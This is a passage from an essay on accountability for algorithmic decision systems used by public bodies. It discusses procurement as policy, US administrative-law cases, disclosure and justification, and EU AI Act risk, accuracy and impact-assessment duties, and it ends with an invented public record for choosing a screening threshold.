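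The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Two companies could set different tiers for the same danger, and one could release a model that the other would hold back. But the EU's AI Office receives the companies' frameworks, so it can compare them and ask the more permissive company to explain its tiers.

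## Who may decide, and what must be made public

Whether outsiders can influence the decision to go ahead also matters for systems much simpler than general-purpose models. It matters most when a public body uses them, because someone with a welfare claim or a criminal trial cannot go elsewhere, as a shopper who dislikes a company's methods usually can.

### How a purchase becomes a policy

Public bodies often buy their AI instead of building it. In 2023 Senator Gary Peters said that US federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes this figure and adds that experts think the share is higher in state and local government.

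Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies often make policy through such purchases without the safeguards that policy normally requires. A US agency that wants to change people's rights by writing a rule usually has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons that a court can review, but contracts are exempt. Purchasing law mostly covers matters such as price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. An agency may never learn what risk threshold a vendor has built into its software, even though it would have to defend the same threshold if it wrote it into a regulation.

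In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about reoffending scores, the courts never established how the COMPAS software used a defendant's gender. The US government cited this uncertainty as a reason for the Supreme Court not to hear the appeal. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever discussed the question. The state also had not tested the scores on its own population, although a report it received had stressed the need to do so.

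In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture stopped several grocery stores from accepting food stamps because a computer system had found signs of fraud. The stores served mainly Muslim East African customers. The suspicious signs included large purchases minutes apart and bills in whole dollars. A reporter found that these patterns had ordinary explanations. Women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought in bulk, and customers ordered meat by the dollar, sometimes buying a whole goat to freeze. By applying one model of suspicious spending to everybody, whoever chose it had decided, probably without realising it, to treat these habits as evidence of fraud.

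Agencies may be unable to explain such decisions even when someone asks. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or what would count as success. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* suggests that some local government purchases may not even go through the usual bidding process.

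### When US courts have demanded reasons

Mulligan and Bamberger support their argument with cases in which agencies had chosen a number or a formula too casually.

| Case | What the agency did | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974) | Issued guidelines and a scoring table for how long prisoners should serve | The public should have had a chance to comment, because the scores had a substantial effect on release |
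| *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987) | Set exact limits for contaminants in food and called them guidance | The limits were binding in practice, so the agency should have taken comments |
| *United Mine Workers v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1990) | Assessed carbon monoxide monitors by their false negatives and ignored their false positives | The agency had to reconsider and give better reasons |
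| *Hoctor v. US Department of Agriculture* (1996) | Used an internal memo to turn a rule requiring "appropriate" fences for dangerous animals into one requiring eight-foot fences | The agency could not turn a general standard into a number with so little procedure |

The mining case most closely resembles the choice between settings A and B. A health authority would make the same mistake as the mining agency if it chose A after discussing the 150 extra cases A finds but not the 760 extra false alarms.

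Mulligan and Bamberger derive two tests from such rulings for whether a design choice is really policy: whether it limits what officials can decide later, and whether it involves a value judgement between different ways of carrying out the law. A threshold for investigating welfare applicants meets both tests, while software that orders office supplies normally meets neither.

These rulings concerned rules that agencies had made themselves, so applying the rulings to purchased software is an argument by analogy. In *Pickus*, the parole board called its guidelines non-binding, but the court answered that they "cannot help but focus the decisionmaker's attention" on the listed factors. A risk score probably has a similar effect on a busy official, even if the agency describes it as advice that staff are free to ignore.

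Agencies would need technical help to give good reasons. Mulligan and Bamberger suggest a central team of experts, modelled on federal units such as 18F, which the government closed in 2025. They also recommend "contestable design", which means building systems so that staff can see and question the settings that involve value judgements. A simple example would be a threshold control that shows the numbers of false positives and false negatives as staff move it.

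### Disclosure, justification and a share in the decision

People who call for accountability may want different things: disclosure, justification or a share in the decision. In the screening programme, the authority would disclose its choice by publishing the setting and its error counts, and justify it by explaining why it chose A over B. Residents would share in the decision if they, or people they elected, had some power over the choice before the authority made it.

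Disclosure alone can achieve very little. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, imagines that developers of reoffending scores release all the data behind them. Neither a judge nor a defendant with a high score would know what to do with the data. Publishing the cut-off between risk levels would be more useful, but it still wouldn't explain why the developers chose that cut-off. Eaglin points out that the cut-off is a judgment about how much risk society should tolerate, and that different tools set it at different levels.

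Requiring people to justify their choices can expose conflicts that disclosure leaves for others to find. Minnesota did not allow judges to consider offences without a conviction when sentencing, but Eaglin found that agencies there recommended sentences using a tool that counted past arrests. A lawyer with the list of factors might have noticed this, but only after the tool was in use. If the agencies had first had to justify each factor under state law, they would have faced the conflict before anyone received a score. Having to give reasons also reveals weak ones. For example, one team of developers defined reoffending as a new arrest because the data were readily available and the team had little time.

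Eaglin thinks the communities where courts use these tools should also help decide what goes into them. States could invite comments on each important choice, hold public hearings and votes on which tool to adopt, or define reoffending in legislation. These options give the public very different amounts of power, because an agency can read comments and change nothing, but it has to follow a statute.

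The three demands do not apply equally well to private firms. The case for disclosure is strongest, because buyers and affected people need error counts whoever runs the system, and a firm can usually publish them without revealing its code. Justification is a reasonable demand when a firm controls access to something people need, such as credit or work. It becomes more important if many firms use the same vendor, because an applicant rejected by one lender may then be rejected by the others too. The case for a share in the decision is weakest for a company whose customers can easily leave. But when a vendor supplies a court or a welfare office, the public's claim should depend on what the system decides rather than who built it.

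The AI Act makes a similar distinction in its rules on assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty to assess these effects covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. It also covers certain other private uses, including credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance.

### Objections to participation and publication

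Mona Sloane and co-authors warn that participation in machine learning can be a token gesture or a form of unpaid labour. An organisation can invite people to a workshop after it has made every important decision, then cite their attendance as approval. Some contributors are paid, but Branford and Kraft note that those who write and label test cases for benchmarks often have low, unstable pay. Organisers can reduce these problems by paying participants, telling them in advance which decisions they can change, and publishing what participants changed.

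Johannes Himmelreich objected in 2022 that efforts to "democratise" AI may duplicate or weaken existing democratic institutions. A volunteer panel has no voters to answer to, and an elected council might use it to avoid taking responsibility for an unpopular decision. This is a good argument against setting up a new panel for every system, but a much weaker one against the proposals of Mulligan and Bamberger or Eaglin, which rely largely on agencies, public comment and legislatures. Giving Amsterdam's elected council a vote on Smart Check, which councillors learned of in the month its pilot was due to begin, would have strengthened an existing institution. Existing procedures have their own gaps, however. No disability group answered the British government's call for evidence on driverless cars.

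Another objection is that people's preferences are a bad guide to some criteria. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should have to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even where people reward something else, such as flattery. But they accept that people can legitimately disagree about goals. Advice about education, for example, could aim to raise earnings, increase students' independence or strengthen civic life. For the screening programme, this suggests that residents should not vote on how many people A misses, but could reasonably vote on how bad a missed case is. The division is useful, although some questions involve both kinds of judgement, including whether to count a borderline growth as a case.

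Publishing criteria can also help people cheat, and Mulligan and Bamberger note that cities have cited this risk when refusing to release information about their algorithms. The risk depends on what is published. Suppose a tax office announces that it considers one missed error as bad as nine needless investigations. If its risk scores are calibrated, anyone can work out that it investigates returns with a risk above 10%. But a tax evader would need the scoring formula to know which returns score below that. The office could therefore publish how it weighs the two errors and how many of each it makes, and show the formula only to an auditor. In welfare, publishing what triggers an investigation might even help, if honest applicants then correct their paperwork.

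Companies can also game a published metric. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the company used different models for different benchmarks. Having someone outside the company run the tests would address the cheating directly, whereas keeping the metric secret would deprive buyers of information.

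The most serious practical objection is delay. Eaglin accepts that public involvement would slow the development of risk tools, and replies that the justice system has survived a long time without them. That reply is weak, because judges' unaided guesses also send people to prison who would not have reoffended. Whether a delay is justified depends on how much harm it does and how much the consultation is likely to prevent. For example, suppose the screening programme covers 10,000 people a year and would start at setting B unless a three-month consultation changed the choice to A. If k is 8, three months without screening does as much harm as missing about 69 cases, while using A instead of B for five years prevents harm equal to about 275 missed cases. The consultation is worth the wait if it has more than about a one-in-four chance of changing the setting. The authority could also avoid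 most of the delay by starting at B and consulting while the programme runs.

### Who does the judging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own rules on criteria for what it calls high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and law enforcement. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the risk that remains after safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the sentence setting this requirement does not specify who makes the judgment.

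In practice the first to judge is the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider also checks its own compliance. The authorities that enforce the Act can disagree, but usually only once the system is on the market.

Article 9 gives the provider limited guidance on how to judge. It requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Moving from B to A prevents 150 missed cases, while moving from A to B prevents 760 false alarms. Both moves are technically feasible, but each reduces one risk and increases the other, so the requirement to reduce risk cannot settle which to choose.

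Legal scholars have tried to make the test more precise. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original proposal unworkable. It supported amendments to introduce reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis, along with more guidance from regulators and more stakeholder involvement. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* interprets acceptable risk partly through the safety-regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Roughly, a company may stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

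Suppose that having a doctor check every low score would cost €1 million and reduce the cases missed at setting A from 50 to 40. That is €100,000 for each extra person found. Whether the expense is reasonable depends on how bad a missed case is, so the principle still requires a value judgement. Its advantage is that the provider would have to state and defend that judgement.

Article 9 also requires providers to test systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This makes it harder for them to pick a flattering criterion after seeing the results. But providers choose the metrics and thresholds themselves, and they can choose thresholds that their systems have already met in informal trials. The article does not require them to consult affected people or publish their choices.

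Providers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges them to explain this information to deployers, the organisations that use the system, without misleading statements. A provider selling the screening system at setting B could truthfully declare an accuracy of 96.1%, but a health authority could not work out from that figure how many people the system misses. Buyers should therefore ask for all four counts at several thresholds and write this requirement into the contract.

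Article 27 separately requires deployers to describe, before using a system, how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, how people will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. They must send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires public authorities to enter a summary in an EU database, although the part that covers police uses is closed to the public. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, question whether this model is adequate, partly because AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies.

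According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to high-risk systems under Article 6(2), which are those on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Medical devices usually count as high-risk under Article 6(1) instead, so a health authority choosing between A and B for the screening programme would probably not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, though medical device law would apply.

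National governments could require more. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed, but that providers' duties are the same throughout the EU. If so, a country could make its public bodies publish their error-cost ratios, but could not impose its own acceptance level on every company that sells there.

### Standards and the postponed dates

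Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of what the Act leaves open, and the European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission has approved a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* sets out.

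Critics object that standards committees will end up making value choices. To write a standard for bias testing, a committee may have to choose which rate should be equal between groups, the question that divided people over Smart Check. Large companies can pay experts to attend meetings for years, while a patients' group or a welfare charity usually cannot. Nobody elects the committee, and most people affected by its decision will never hear of it.

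Defenders reply that legislators lack the expertise to write test procedures, that following a standard is voluntary, and that a standard can prescribe a process without prescribing values. For example, it could require a provider to name the groups it compared and explain its choice of metric. These are fair points, but a company that ignores an approved standard has to prove compliance another way, which may be expensive. A standard limited to process also leaves the value judgement to the company. If citizens should make that judgement instead, a legislature or public regulator has to take responsibility for it.

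Refusing to write official standards would not keep values out either, because informal standards develop anyway. Branford and Kraft cite RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that uses the Perspective API service to score how toxic a text is. It became an accepted standard in assessments of responsible AI despite its known biases. Outsiders can at least lobby the members of a formal committee and comment on its draft.

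The official standards are still unfinished in late 2026. The duties on many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and systems for checking compliance. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, lists the Commission's guidelines as unfinished too.

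The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses in the first group, and medical devices in the second. Because of the postponement, companies don't yet have to meet requirements that nobody has fully explained, but job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for protection.

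One amendment should make it easier to compare groups. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new regulation extends this permission to deployers and covers other AI systems, with the same safeguards. This will give a city or hospital a clearer legal basis for testing a purchased system on its own population.

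### What each instrument makes a body reveal

Public bodies have several ways of accounting for their systems, and each leaves out something that a critic would need.

| Instrument | What the body reveals | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | Purpose, data, the role of staff and which assessments it carried out | Error counts, threshold and error-cost ratio |
| Impact assessment under Article 27 | Intended use, groups affected, risks and oversight, mainly to the regulator | Alternatives it rejected and how it weighed one error against another |
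| Public consultation | A proposal and, under US rule-making procedure, the reasons for the final decision | Options it never proposed, and results after launch |
| Independent audit | Whatever the auditor has a right to inspect | Anything outside the auditor's remit, and the whole report if nobody has to publish it |

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register explains procedure in unusual detail. It names the sources of the data and describes how three employees in turn would check an application, investigate it and make the final decision. It also claims that the model can identify applications worth investigating "better than a staff member". The entry gives no figures that would have let readers check this claim, and the pilot did not support it.

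An audit can supply such figures, and it is the only one of the four that includes an independent test of the system. But the police face searches show that an independent test does not inform the public if the body that commissioned it withholds the results. Consultation is the best of the four for drawing out reasons, provided it comes before the decision. A body that wants to be accountable therefore needs to consult on the criteria, have the results audited, and record the consultation and the audit in a register open to anyone.

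### A public record for settings A and B

The register entry could be a short record of how the body chose its criteria. The example below is for the screening programme, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find people with the condition while treatment still works well. Everyone flagged is offered a blood test. |
| People affected | 10,000 adults a year, of whom about 500 have the condition. |
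| Options considered | Setting A: 50 missed, 950 false alarms. Setting B: 200 missed, 190 false alarms. No programme: 500 missed, no false alarms. We did not test settings between A and B. |
| Error-cost ratio | k = 8, the median answer from a paid panel of 20 residents. Their answers ranged from 3 to 30. A is better than B at any value above 5.07. |
| Groups compared | Women: 230 of 250 cases found, 500 false alarms among 4,750 healthy women. Men: 220 of 250 cases found, 450 false alarms among 4,750 healthy men. We did not compare ethnic groups, because the test included too few cases from minorities. |
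| Who decided | The board of the regional health authority chose A by seven votes to two on 4 March 2027. |
| Dissent | Two members put k at 4, because a false alarm means weeks of worry. At that value B is better: its errors equal 990 false alarms, against 1,150 for A. |
| Next review | 4 March 2028, or earlier if the base rate falls below 3.2% or a biopsy replaces the blood test. |

The record lets people with different complaints find where they disagree. Someone who thinks k should be 4 can see that two board members agreed and that this value would have changed the result, while someone who prefers 20 can see that the board would still have chosen A. A man can ask why the system finds 88% of cases among men and 92% among women. A minority patient can see that nobody knows how well the system works for people like them, and can press the authority to find out.

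It also makes gaps obvious. The authority admits that it never tested a setting between A and B, and such a setting might be better than either. If the board had rejected the idea of an error-cost ratio, it could have written its reason in that row, such as a duty to find at least 85% of cases. Readers could still work out from the counts which values of k were consistent with the decision.

The same arithmetic gives the conditions for an early review. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same but the base rate falls below about 3.2%, A produces more than eight extra false alarms for each extra case it finds, so a board with k at 8 should switch to B. Following up with a biopsy would lower k, which might also change the choice.

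A record like this goes out of date if nobody has to maintain it, as Amsterdam's register entry did. The health authority could prevent this by making its permission to use the system expire on the review date. The board would then have to look at the new figures and vote again before staff could flag anyone else.
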